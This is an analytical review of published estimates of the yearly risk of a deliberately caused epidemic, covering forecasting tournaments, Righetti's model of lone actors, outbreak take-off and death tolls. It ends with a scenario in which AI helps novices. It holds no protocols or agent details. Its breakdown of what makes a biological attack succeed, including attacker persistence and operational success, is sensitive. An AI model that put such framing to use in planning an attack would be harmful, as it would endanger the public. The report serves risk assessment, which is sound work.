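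The Institute took the participants' reasons from the teams' joint accounts and does not say which group gave which reason. Many forecasters thought biological weapons had limited strategic value and noted the lack of effective past examples. Biological weapons are hard to develop and aim, and a state or terrorist group has other ways to kill. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, and that its indiscriminate effects would not put off a group that wanted to kill everyone. Most teams thought technology would enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen, but they disagreed about how hard making one would remain and whether anyone who had one would succeed in using it.

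They also disagreed about what to count in a base rate. Most counted only attacks that would have met the question's definition, which gave zero for most kinds of attack. Some wanted to include failed attempts, or cases where a group would probably have used such a weapon if it could have got one.

Debate did not bring the groups' forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens closer together. Between the first and last surveys, the superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Participants had not discussed this question in the tournament, so the result only indirectly tests whether debate persuades people. But the teams did discuss the question about 1% of humanity, and the experts' median on it was still more than twice the superforecasters'.

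Their records so far give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. But those questions covered many subjects besides biology, and accuracy about events within three years may not carry over to forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

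Public forecasting platforms provide few usable figures. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.17% chance (about 0.002% a year) that a biological disaster would reduce the world's population by more than 95% by 2100. That outcome is precisely defined but much too extreme to compare with an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

### Which figures can serve as a baseline

Lugar's 2.1% a year can't serve as a baseline for a human-caused epidemic. The survey question referred to "numerous fatalities" without stating a minimum, so a respondent might have counted an attack like the 2001 anthrax letters. It also excluded attacks by states. Boddie and colleagues asked about a "large-scale" attack, which is a similarly unclear threshold, and the experts disagreed too much for any single figure to summarize their answers well.

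Any disaster that kills 1% or 10% of humanity also kills more than 100,000 people, so the XPT's questions about disasters of that size can set a minimum for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Someone who accepts the experts' 0.14% a year must give such an epidemic at least that probability, which is nearly half the 0.3% baseline in the Institute's 2025 survey.

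The closest match to that baseline is the superforecasters' 0.67% a year for attacks killing at least 100,000 people. Their estimate is more than twice as high, even though it leaves out accidents, which the 2025 question probably included. One reason may be that it is an average over 28 years in which most teams expected attacks to become easier. A yearly rate that rose steadily from 0.2% to 1.14% would have the same average. Another reason may be that forecasters imagined several attacks in one war, which would raise the expected number of attacks much more than the chance of at least one.

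The XPT figures also reflect what forecasters expected of AI, because the Institute asked them to take everything into account, although forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. A superforecaster who expected AI to make attacks easier by 2050 would already have included that in her answer, so adding a separate estimate of AI's effect would count it twice.

The XPT superforecasters' figure for non-state actors, 0.038 expected events by 2050, comes to about 0.14% a year, almost the same as Righetti's 0.15% baseline for lone actors. The match does not confirm his estimate, because the XPT figure includes organised groups and uses a death threshold ten times as high, while Righetti's leaves out AI assistance.

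## A model that multiplies actors, ability and intent

In the XPT, the experts' forecasts for the total danger were hard to reconcile with their forecasts for the separate routes to it. Researchers who use a decomposition model avoid this mismatch because they estimate only the factors and calculate the total from them. They can use separate evidence for each factor, and anyone who rejects the total has to say which factor is wrong. The drawback is that errors also multiply. If five factors are each 1.5 times too high, the total is 7.6 times too high.

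### Two earlier models

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether many actors with few resources pose a greater danger than a few powerful ones. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In their model, an actor's chance of completing each step follows an S-shaped curve as power increases, rising slowly for weak actors, then steeply, then slowly again near certainty. The number of actors falls as power rises, according to a power law.

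Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing each step of an attack, a hundred strong actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try. If the attack takes five steps, 10 weak actors and 59 strong ones would succeed on average. If it takes only three, 1,000 weak actors and 73 strong ones would. *Who Should We Fear More* finds the same pattern. A powerful actor would probably be behind any event that happened, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

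Montague (2023) instead describes the result as showing that weak actors together make up most of the danger, but this is true only for a short chain. Montague also repeats the original paper's caveat that one step much harder than the others might overturn the conclusion about which actors matter. In the three-step example, lowering the weak actors' chance of success at one step from 10% to 0.01% reduces their expected successes from 1,000 to one.

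Walsh (2024) applies a five-step chain to AI in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*. He gives each scenario a probability and a consequence, then pairs it with a copy in which the actor also uses AI. The difference in risk between the two is AI's contribution.

For a worked example, Walsh took data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people completed five written planning tasks, half with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Experts had scored the answers for accuracy out of ten. He used the scores as stand-ins for the chance of success at each step and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. His simulation gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

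Those totals correspond to success rates of 0.5% and 1.7% for the whole chain. If all five steps were equally hard, the rates would be about 35% and 44% per step, so a gap of nine percentage points at each step more than triples the result. But Walsh says OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and multiplying five scores can turn a difference that may be noise into a large effect. Scoring four out of ten on a written answer also doesn't mean the writer has a 40% chance of carrying out the task, and Walsh acknowledges that planning and execution are different abilities. His figures also assume that somebody is trying, so they can't give a yearly probability without an estimate of how often people try.

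### Six factors

Righetti includes that estimate. His six-factor model for lone actors has this form:

expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × intent × take-off probability × deaths per epidemic

The first five factors give the yearly number of epidemics, which at such low rates is practically the same as the chance of at least one. The first four mean the following:

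- **Actors** are people with a given level of education who could afford the necessary equipment.
- **Laboratory success** is the share of them who would manage the laboratory work if they tried, with a working laboratory and no interference from the police.
- **Operational success** is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection.
- **Intent** is the share of people who set out to cause an epidemic in a given year and spend at least a month on it.

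Righetti estimates these factors separately for people with PhDs in laboratory-based biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM graduates), and everyone else. The table gives his central values. The rows marked with an asterisk are products of these values, calculated by hand.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
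| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could succeed* | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Capable attackers per year* | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Share of the baseline* | 74% | 19% | 6% |

The three groups together produce 0.0081 capable attackers a year, which is a yearly chance of about 0.8%, or roughly one attacker every 120 years. With a take-off probability of 20%, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% a year. Righetti's own estimate comes from 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every factor from a range. The median is 0.15%, with a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%.

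That interval extends much further above the median than below it. The mean is the better figure for the chance in a single year. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), their mean is about 0.35%, more than twice the published baseline.

Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline even though they make up less than 0.1% of the actors. The two larger groups contain more people who could succeed, but Righetti thinks a PhD is ten times as likely as a STEM graduate to try. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that for long chains, a few able actors add more risk than a large number of weak ones.

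The published tables contain some inconsistencies. In the tables of results, Righetti labels the operational row as the percentage who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but he uses the values as success rates, and elsewhere he calls nearly the same figures success rates. Taking the label literally would give about 306,000 people who could succeed, compared with 89,000 in his simulation and 124,000 in the hand calculation. His summary table gives 33% for STEM graduates and others where the body of the report gives 26%, and one table gives the laboratory success rate of others as 0.05% instead of 0.1%. These last two differences matter little, because the baseline stays between 0.15% and 0.18% with any combination of these values.

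### Counting the people

Righetti rates the evidence for the number of actors as strong. He takes the number of people who earn each degree in the United States in a year, then multiplies it by the number of graduating classes still of working age and by the share of graduates who could afford the equipment. He then scales the result up to the world. For STEM graduates, this gives 435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5, or about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

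The same steps give about 87,000 biology PhDs (2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5). The multiplier is 16 because fewer people took such degrees in the past and some older skills are out of date. Righetti raised this total to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. Using 87,000 would lower the baseline from 0.16% to 0.11%, so nearly a third of the baseline depends on evidence the public can't check.

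The count also depends on who qualifies as an expert. Righetti cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's estimate that more than 500 people a year earn US doctorates with the relevant skills, about a fifth of Righetti's own figure. Righetti includes people who would still have to learn some of those skills, and allows for this by using a lower rate of laboratory success, 20%. Combining Esvelt's count with that rate would therefore adjust for the missing skills twice.

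### Laboratory success and persistence

People's chance of succeeding in the laboratory depends on how long they keep trying, so Righetti begins with a persistence curve, in which about half the people still trying drop out each time the total effort doubles. Out of 100 people who put in one month, 50 reach two months, 25 reach four and about eight reach a year. He is unsure of the dropout rate and allows for 30% to 65% at each doubling.

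Rose Hadshar supplied much of the evidence by judging how long past plots had lasted. Of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 23% lasted a year. Of 14 plots by lone actors since 2001, mostly with explosives, at least 7% did. Many of these plots ended in arrest and might otherwise have continued for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in any record, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

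Righetti then combined persistence with the chance of success after a given time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. On the persistence curve, about 17% of those who start would stop between three and six months, 8% would stop between six and twelve months, and another 8% would last at least a year. Multiplying each share by the chance for the last milestone that group reached, then adding the results, gives about 1%, which is his central value. By his calculation, 63% of the successes come from people who persist for at least a year.

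For PhDs, this method gives about 11%. Righetti also cites Rose and colleagues (2024), whose 12 experts put the chance at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0% to 5% for novices. His own comparison with error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, gives roughly 13% for experts and 0.02% for novices. He settled on 20% for PhDs (range 5% to 50%) and 1% for STEM graduates (range 0.1% to 4%).

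The ranges are wide because the people Righetti interviewed disagreed about how difficult the task is. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed. The first group emphasised skills that people can learn only through practice. The second replied that many of the case studies behind this argument date from the 1980s and 1990s. He knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do at laboratory work, so he could not settle the disagreement with data.

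He also assumes that all three groups are equally persistent. The survey gave some support for this, but PhDs might keep going longer because they have better reason to expect success. If so, the 20% figure for PhDs is too low, and correcting it would raise the baseline almost in proportion.

### Success outside the laboratory

Righetti bases his estimate of operational success on rates from terrorism and other crime. The attack databases suggest a success rate of about 20% for people who seek biological agents. Studies of lone-actor terrorists find that about a quarter reveal specific intentions beforehand, which he takes to mean that at most three quarters could succeed. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target (6%), a rate he treats as a minimum because presidents are heavily guarded. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists (78%), a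 rate he treats as a maximum because the thieves were better resourced and the cases were probably not typical.

These comparisons suggest a rate of about 20% for novices in general, but the model requires the rate among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. If they succeeded because they are unusually able or determined, they should also do better than average outside it. The correct product is therefore P(laboratory) × P(operations | laboratory), where the vertical bar means "given".

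For example, suppose that one graduate in a hundred is exceptionally able, with a 50% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 60% chance outside it. The other 99 have chances of 0.5% and 20%. The group averages are about 1% and 20%, which multiply to 0.2%. But about half of the people who succeed in the laboratory are the exceptionally able ones, so the true rate of success at both is 0.4%, twice the product of the averages. If laboratory success were mostly luck, it would be unrelated to success outside the laboratory, and the product would be correct.

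Several of Righetti's reviewers raised this problem. To keep the model simple, he raised the operational rate by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation. The size of the adjustment is unclear, because he writes that he raises the rate for novices from about 20% to 50%, but his table has 26%. At 50%, the baseline would be 0.20%, and the PhDs' share would fall to 60%.

Walsh's simulation has the same weakness because he drew the score for each step separately. A person who writes a good answer to one planning task will often write a good answer to the next, with or without a chatbot.

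### How many people would try

Multiplying each group's rate of intent by its size gives 0.045 PhDs, 0.6 STEM graduates and 2 others, so the model implies that about 2.6 people a year start trying to cause an epidemic. About one in 330 of them would be able to cause one. PhDs account for less than 2% of the attempts but about three quarters of the successes.

These figures are high compared with the known cases. Hadshar identified about two STEM graduates in past plots who might have switched to an epidemic agent, and Righetti treats this as a rate of two attempts in thirty years. His central value implies 18 attempts by STEM graduates in the same period. He has reason to go higher because some plots never reach the databases, but his model assumes about nine times as many attempts as were counted.

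Righetti also compares intent with attempts on US presidents, which he puts at about 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million people a year. The 400 million figure looks far too low. His count starts at the end of the Second World War, when the United States already had about 140 million people. Even at that population, eighty years would amount to 11 billion person-years, giving a rate below 0.003 per million. Unless he meant a much smaller population, the comparison supports a far lower rate than the one he draws from it.

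The survey's estimates, by contrast, ranged up to 100 per million for STEM graduates, which would mean 2,000 new plotters a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he treats the survey as an upper bound. For a lower bound, he estimates how many people hold beliefs that might motivate such an attack and how often people with extreme beliefs turn to violence, which gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million.

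The baseline depends most on intent among PhDs. A rate of 0.3 per million means one attempt every 22 years, and Righetti's range is from one every two years to one every 220. He gives this group the highest rate because its members are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to expect success. He also notes that the suspect in the 2001 letter attacks was a researcher who worked with the agent used. These are sensible reasons to expect a higher rate, but they don't show that it should be ten times as high. If PhDs were no more likely to try than STEM graduates, the baseline would fall from 0.16% to about 0.05%.

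Intent and ability may also be related within each group, but the model gives a would-be attacker the same chance of success as any other member who tried. The baseline is too high if people who want to cause an epidemic tend to be less competent than their peers, as many past attackers seem to have been, and too low if the most able people are more willing to try because they expect to succeed. Righetti allows for this link between groups by giving PhDs a higher rate, and suggests that later models could include it formally.

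Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their median baseline was 0.1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%, and the experts alone gave 0.2%. The superforecasters assumed more intent than Righetti did, and their range for STEM graduates was about three times as high as his. Both groups gave less-educated people a lower chance of operational success. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own, which weakens the agreement on the total as evidence. For some factors, their individual ranges did not overlap. The summary of Righetti's report on GovAI's website gives the baseline as 0.1%, which matches the reviewers' median, not his own.

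### What the model leaves out

Righetti deliberately left states, larger groups, accidents and non-transmissible agents out of the model. He chose lone actors because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference for them. He chose transmissible agents because few other biological attacks could kill as many people.

The actors excluded by these two choices may still be dangerous. States and well-resourced groups may already have the necessary skills, so AI might change their chances less, but they still belong in any estimate of the total risk. Righetti quotes Montague's view that lone actors lack the resources and that small, ideologically motivated organisations are the most relevant threat. Some of those organisations would have more than five members and fall outside the model.

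Righetti calls his results a lower bound on the total risk partly because of these omissions. They are a lower bound only in the sense that he leaves out other sources of risk, since his estimates for lone actors, including the baseline, could be too high. If all three rates of intent were ten times lower, the baseline would fall to 0.016%, and the excluded actors would have to add more than 0.13 percentage points for the total to reach the 0.15% he reports for lone actors alone.

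## Whether a release becomes an epidemic, and how many die

The first four factors of Righetti's model imply about a 0.8% chance per year that someone able to cause an epidemic tries to. His baseline for an actual epidemic is a fifth of that, because he thinks most releases would not spread far. The fifth factor, the take-off probability, is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, the threshold he chose. The sixth is the number of deaths in such an epidemic. The public evidence on both comes mainly from natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.

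### Why an outbreak can die out

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The basic reproduction number, R0, is R in a population where nobody is immune. In a real population R is usually lower, because some people are immune and others take precautions. If R0 is 2 and 60% of people are immune, R is 0.8.

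When R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak ends. Ten cases at R = 0.8 lead to an average of 50 infections, including the first ten (10 / (1 − 0.8)). *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can still occur when R is below 1 if a few people infect many others, but 10,000 deaths from a small start would be extremely unlikely.

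When R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing, but it may also die out by chance while it is small. The simplest model is a branching process in which each infected person next either infects someone else or recovers, with odds of R to 1. At R = 1.5, there is a 60% chance of another infection and a 40% chance of recovery. After an infection there are two infectious people, and the outbreak ends only if both of their chains of infection end. If q is the chance that one person's chain dies out, then q = 0.4 + 0.6q². The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Whenever R is above 1, the smaller solution is the correct one, and it equals 1/R.

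The chance that n independent cases all fail to start an epidemic is (1/R)^n. At R = 1.5, that is 67% for a single case and about 2% for ten.

Real diseases often spread less evenly than this. Many infected people infect nobody, while a few infect dozens. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) showed that uneven spread makes extinction more likely at the same R, because the first patient probably infects nobody. The parameter k measures this unevenness. It is 1 in the simplest branching process and lower when fewer people cause most of the infections. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* reproduces the 2005 result with a later model, using R = 3 and k = 0.16, which is close to the estimate of k for SARS. At these values, a single case starts a lasting outbreak 24% of the time, compared with 67% under the 1/R formula.

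The same calculation at R = 1.5 gives the following chances of extinction:

| How evenly the disease spreads | One case dies out | Ten cases all die out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally infectious | 42% | 0.02% |
| Simplest branching process (k = 1) | 67% | 2% |
| Very uneven (k = 0.16) | 90% | 34% |

For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated k at about 0.1, with roughly 10% of infected people causing 80% of further infections. But a review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found estimates ranging from 0.01 to 0.72.

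Uneven spread matters much less once an outbreak has grown. At R = 1.5 and k = 0.16, an outbreak with a hundred cases has about a one in 40,000 chance of dying out. *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor* similarly found that new variants of the COVID-19 virus died out fairly often when starting from ten infections if R was low and spread was uneven, but rarely when starting from a hundred.

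Chance therefore matters most when an outbreak starts with a single person, as it would after many laboratory accidents. For larger outbreaks, the main uncertainty is whether R exceeds 1 in today's population. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that R is 1.5 and a 60% chance that it is 0.8. With ten initial cases and k = 1, the probability of take-off is then about 39%. More initial cases could raise it to at most 40%, because the outbreak would still fade if R were 0.8.

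The threshold of 10,000 deaths adds little difficulty if R is above 1 and nobody contains the outbreak. In a simple model with R = 1.5, an epidemic eventually infects 58% of the population, or more than 4.5 billion people worldwide, so it would pass the threshold even if it killed only one in every 400,000 people infected.

### Three estimates multiplied

Righetti multiplies three terms to get the take-off probability, and he withholds much of his reasoning because the details are sensitive:

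- a 40% chance that any agent already known to science could cause an epidemic today
- a 50% chance that the attacker would identify such an agent
- an 80% chance that it would then spread widely, despite chance and any countermeasures

The product is 16%, which he rounds to about 20%, with a 90% credible interval of 10% to 40%. The rounding alone raises the hand-calculated baseline from 0.13% to 0.16% a year.

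The 40% is the hardest term to check. A 2016 report by Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy whose accident estimates appear earlier, concluded that nobody could use published animal studies to predict how well a modified virus would spread between people. Righetti quotes this finding and notes that laboratory conditions may be a poor guide to human spread. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wrote similarly in Scientific American in 2015 that methods for predicting pandemic risk had never identified a strain as dangerous before it caused a pandemic. For the same reason, an attacker couldn't be confident that a release would spread.

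The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked experts and superforecasters whether a suitable agent was already known. In both groups, the answers clustered around two peaks. Some of the disagreement came from the wording. A few people who answered above 95% cited past pandemics as proof that such agents exist, but a strain that once spread through a population without immunity might not do so now. Many also seemed unsure whether R should allow for public health measures, as the question intended. Righetti therefore gives the survey little weight and relies heavily on private conversations with experts, which readers can't examine.

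A median is a poor summary of answers like these. If six of eleven people say 5% and five say 95%, the median is 5%, but it jumps to 95% if one of the six switches to 95%. The mean stays near 50% in both cases, although nobody gave an answer close to that.

The disagreement also suggests that the 10% to 40% interval is too narrow. With the other two terms fixed, an estimate of 5% for the first term gives a take-off probability of 2%, and an estimate of 95% gives 38%. The 38% is within the interval, but the 2% is far below it and would reduce the baseline to about 0.016% a year.

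Another problem with multiplying the terms is that the 40% probability that a known agent can cause an epidemic concerns a single fact, which is the same for every attacker. If no known agent can, every attack using one will fail and the yearly baseline is zero. If one can, each attack has a 40% chance (50% × 80%) of causing an epidemic, and the baseline is about 0.32%. The 0.13% figure is the average of these two baselines, weighted by how likely each is.

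In a year with at most one attack, only the average chance that an attack causes an epidemic matters. The average matters less when there are several attacks. If each of five attacks has an independent 16% chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic is 58%, but it is only 37% if all five depend on the same uncertain fact, whether a suitable agent exists. A forecaster who starts with a 40% chance that such an agent exists should lower it to 29% after one attack that did not take off, provided that she knows nothing else about why it failed.

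Righetti applies the same take-off probability to biology PhDs, STEM graduates and everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster among his reviewers both thought the probability should differ by group. A difference seems reasonable for the second term at least, since choosing correctly depends on knowledge. The rate for PhDs matters most because they account for about three quarters of his baseline.

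### Estimates from laboratory accidents

Researchers who study laboratory accidents face a similar question, but they can often assume that the agent spreads well because of the kind of research they assess. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) focused on work meant to create agents with pandemic potential. They thought almost all other research on dangerous organisms could go ahead with little or no risk of global spread. Righetti cites their paper to argue that an outbreak is very hard to contain once several people are infected.

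Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the chance that one laboratory infection leads to extensive spread at 10% or more, and noted that simple branching models give anything from 5% to 60%. Plausible assumptions can produce such a wide range. Under the extinction formula with R = 1.5, a single case leads to a lasting outbreak 33% of the time if k is 1 and about 10% if k is 0.16.

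*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated outbreaks among 1,000 people, 20 of whom worked in a laboratory. Each simulation began with one infected laboratory worker and a disease with an R of about 2. Without routine testing, at least 50 people caught the disease within 100 days in 42% of simulations. The 1/R formula would give a 50% chance of a lasting outbreak. Regular testing of the workers lowered the 42% to between 12% and 30%, depending on how frequent and accurate the tests were and how quickly workers who tested positive went into isolation.

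Cohen and colleagues also cite an estimate by Klotz for 14 laboratories doing one kind of high-risk research. He put the five-year chance of a release into the community at 15.8% and the chance of a pandemic at about 2.5%, so he must have assumed that each release had roughly a 16% chance of causing a pandemic.

| Estimate | Starting point | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Deliberate release | Over 10,000 deaths | 20% (10% to 40%) |
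| Lipsitch and Galvani | One infected laboratory worker | Extensive spread | At least 10% |
| Klotz | Release from a laboratory | Pandemic | About 16% |
| Cohen and colleagues | One infected worker, no routine testing | At least 50 infections | 42% |

Klotz's 16% equals the unrounded product of Righetti's three terms only by coincidence. Most of the uncertainty in the accident estimates is about chance and containment, because they start with few infections and an agent that researchers already suspect spreads well. In Righetti's model, the uncertainty is mostly about whether an agent can spread at all and whether the attacker would choose correctly. His term for what happens afterwards, 80%, is higher than any of the accident estimates.

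Containment also depends on R. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and Fumanelli, 2013) simulated laboratory workers and their contacts, with measures such as isolating the laboratory and the workers' households. Containment required an R0 of 1.5 or lower, and a global epidemic was three to five times less likely if the laboratory was in a rural area. Authorities must also notice the escape in time. The same simulations gave a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect it, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

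Past accidents give some support for low take-off probabilities. Cohen and colleagues cite more than 50 documented human-caused exposures to dangerous pathogens from 1975 to 2016, including laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and 2004, with few deaths in total. But exposure doesn't always lead to infection, and the pathogens surely differed in how well they spread. If the 1977 influenza pandemic or COVID-19 came from a laboratory, at least one release did take off.

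### How deaths vary between epidemics

Estimates of how many people a deliberate epidemic would kill rely mainly on data from natural epidemics. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. The duration and death toll were known for 182 of the epidemics, and another 108 were known to have killed fewer than 10,000 people each.

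An epidemic's intensity is the number of deaths it causes per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 5.7 people per thousand a year, which would be about 46 million a year in a population of 8 billion. The measured intensities fit a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as intensity rises to very high levels. For large epidemics, the distribution follows a power law with an exponent of −0.71, so each tenfold rise in intensity makes an epidemic about five times rarer (10^0.71).

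With a factor of five, epidemics ten times as deadly are five times as rare, so they add twice as many deaths to the long-run total. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds more to the average than the step below it, and the only limit on the average is the number of people alive. If the factor were twenty, the deadlier epidemics would add only half as many deaths as the smaller ones. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected an even slower decline for biological attacks, by a factor of a little over three.

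A hand calculation from the fitted curve shows the effect for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people a year in a population of 8 billion. The ceiling is the highest toll the calculation allows, and any larger epidemic is counted as having that toll.

| Ceiling on deaths per year | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.75 million |
| 100 million | 1.7 million |
| 1 billion | 3.4 million |

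The median is about 120,000 deaths a year whichever ceiling one chooses. With a ceiling of 1 billion, two thirds of the average comes from the roughly one in 190 epidemics that kill more than 100 million people a year. The historical data cannot confirm that part of the curve, because they only range from the equivalent of about 8,000 deaths a year today to just under 80 million.

### The estimate of 2.5 million deaths

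Righetti draws on three studies of epidemic deaths. He takes an average of 2.2 million deaths a year from Marani and colleagues. Glennerster and colleagues (2023) adjusted the same data, partly by using only modern epidemics and removing the most extreme tail, and he reports their average as 1.5 million a year. He assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, which doubles both figures. He takes about 20 million deaths per pandemic from Fan and colleagues (2016), who studied the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century. The first two studies therefore share most of their evidence, and the third covers only a few events.

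Most of the distributions he compares, which include forecasters' answers but not Fan and colleagues' estimate, have averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range drops to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He settles on 2.5 million, with a 90% interval from 0.1 million to 10 million.

The 2.5 million appears to be a mean, since a lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. This would explain the mismatch in his expected deaths described earlier, because a median toll of 1 million gives 1,500 deaths a year, much closer to the 2,000 he reports. Using means throughout, with a yearly probability of about 0.35%, gives nearly 9,000 expected deaths a year, more than four times the published figure.

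Elsewhere in his report, Righetti cites Marani and colleagues for an average of about 300,000 deaths per epidemic. That figure is hard to reconcile with 2.2 million a year, but it would make sense as a median, since the fitted curve gives a median of roughly 240,000 deaths over two years.

His distribution differs from the historical curve at both ends. If it is lognormal with his interval, epidemics that kill more than 100 million people contribute about 3% of the average death toll. It also makes small epidemics unlikely, since 95% of those above his threshold of 10,000 deaths would kill more than 100,000 people. On the historical curve, which uses deaths per year, the corresponding share is about 54%. The lower end of his interval is supposed to represent Ebola, but the official toll of the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was about 11,000.

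The share of small epidemics affects comparisons with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which used a threshold of 100,000 deaths. At that threshold, Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year falls to about 0.14% with his own distribution of deaths and roughly 0.08% with the historical one.

Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. An attacker might have to settle for what is feasible instead of what is deadliest, but is also less likely to end up with the mildest possibilities. Forecasters in the survey, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the historical curve implies. Righetti suggests that such an epidemic may be much harder to cause on purpose. The respondents had seen the historical estimates before answering, so he treats their forecasts as a check on his figure, not as independent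 evidence.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie report Gryphon Scientific's estimate that an outbreak starting in a laboratory would kill 4 million to 80 million people. Even the low end of that range is above Righetti's central estimate, perhaps partly because his figure includes any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and many of those epidemics would never become global.

The death toll also depends on how people respond. In 2021, Marani and colleagues put COVID-19 deaths at about 2.5 million a year. They cite modelling which suggests that uncontrolled spread could have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. An eightfold increase worldwide would have meant about 20 million deaths a year.

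The model draws the take-off probability and the death toll independently, but both tend to rise with R. In the simplest models, raising R from 1.5 to 3 doubles the chance that a single case starts a lasting outbreak, from 33% to 67%, and raises the share of people eventually infected from 58% to 94%. Because nobody knows R in advance, multiplying the average take-off probability by the average death toll underestimates expected deaths. Righetti raises both factors only when he assumes that AI helps discover new agents as well as spreading existing skills.

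## What the model says when AI helps novices

In his first AI scenario, Righetti keeps the take-off probability and the death toll at their baseline values, so AI changes only how many people could cause an epidemic and how many would try. The annual probability of an epidemic from a lone actor's attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. About a third of that rise comes from the effect that his proposed laboratory trial would measure, and the rest comes from other effects he assumes would accompany it.

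### Two capability thresholds

Righetti defines the scenario by two test results, and he doesn't claim that any AI system has achieved them. The first is from a randomised trial of 100 people with undergraduate STEM degrees, who get three months, an equipped laboratory, a budget and a cash incentive to succeed. The control group can use the internet and AI systems about as good as the best of 2023. The other group can also use the best current systems, in versions that don't refuse dangerous questions. AI reaches the threshold if it raises the share of people who complete a virus-synthesis protocol by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%.

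If the two groups are the same size, a 10-point difference is only five people. If five of 50 people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 3% to 22%. Righetti asks readers to assume that a second team could replicate the result, and a replication would narrow this range.

The second threshold concerns planning. STEM graduates get two weeks to write an attack plan with AI's help, and judges chosen by the US national security community grade the plans. To meet the threshold, the plans must average 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory" on the marking scheme. The scheme comes from a 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams of three people with only the internet averaged 3.5.

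### From test results to a yearly probability

The table shows what changes in the model, with arrows running from the baseline to the scenario. Rows marked with an asterisk are hand calculations from the central values.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 (unchanged) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
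| People who could succeed* | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Capable attackers per year* | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |
| Share of the increase* | 12% | 67% | 20% |

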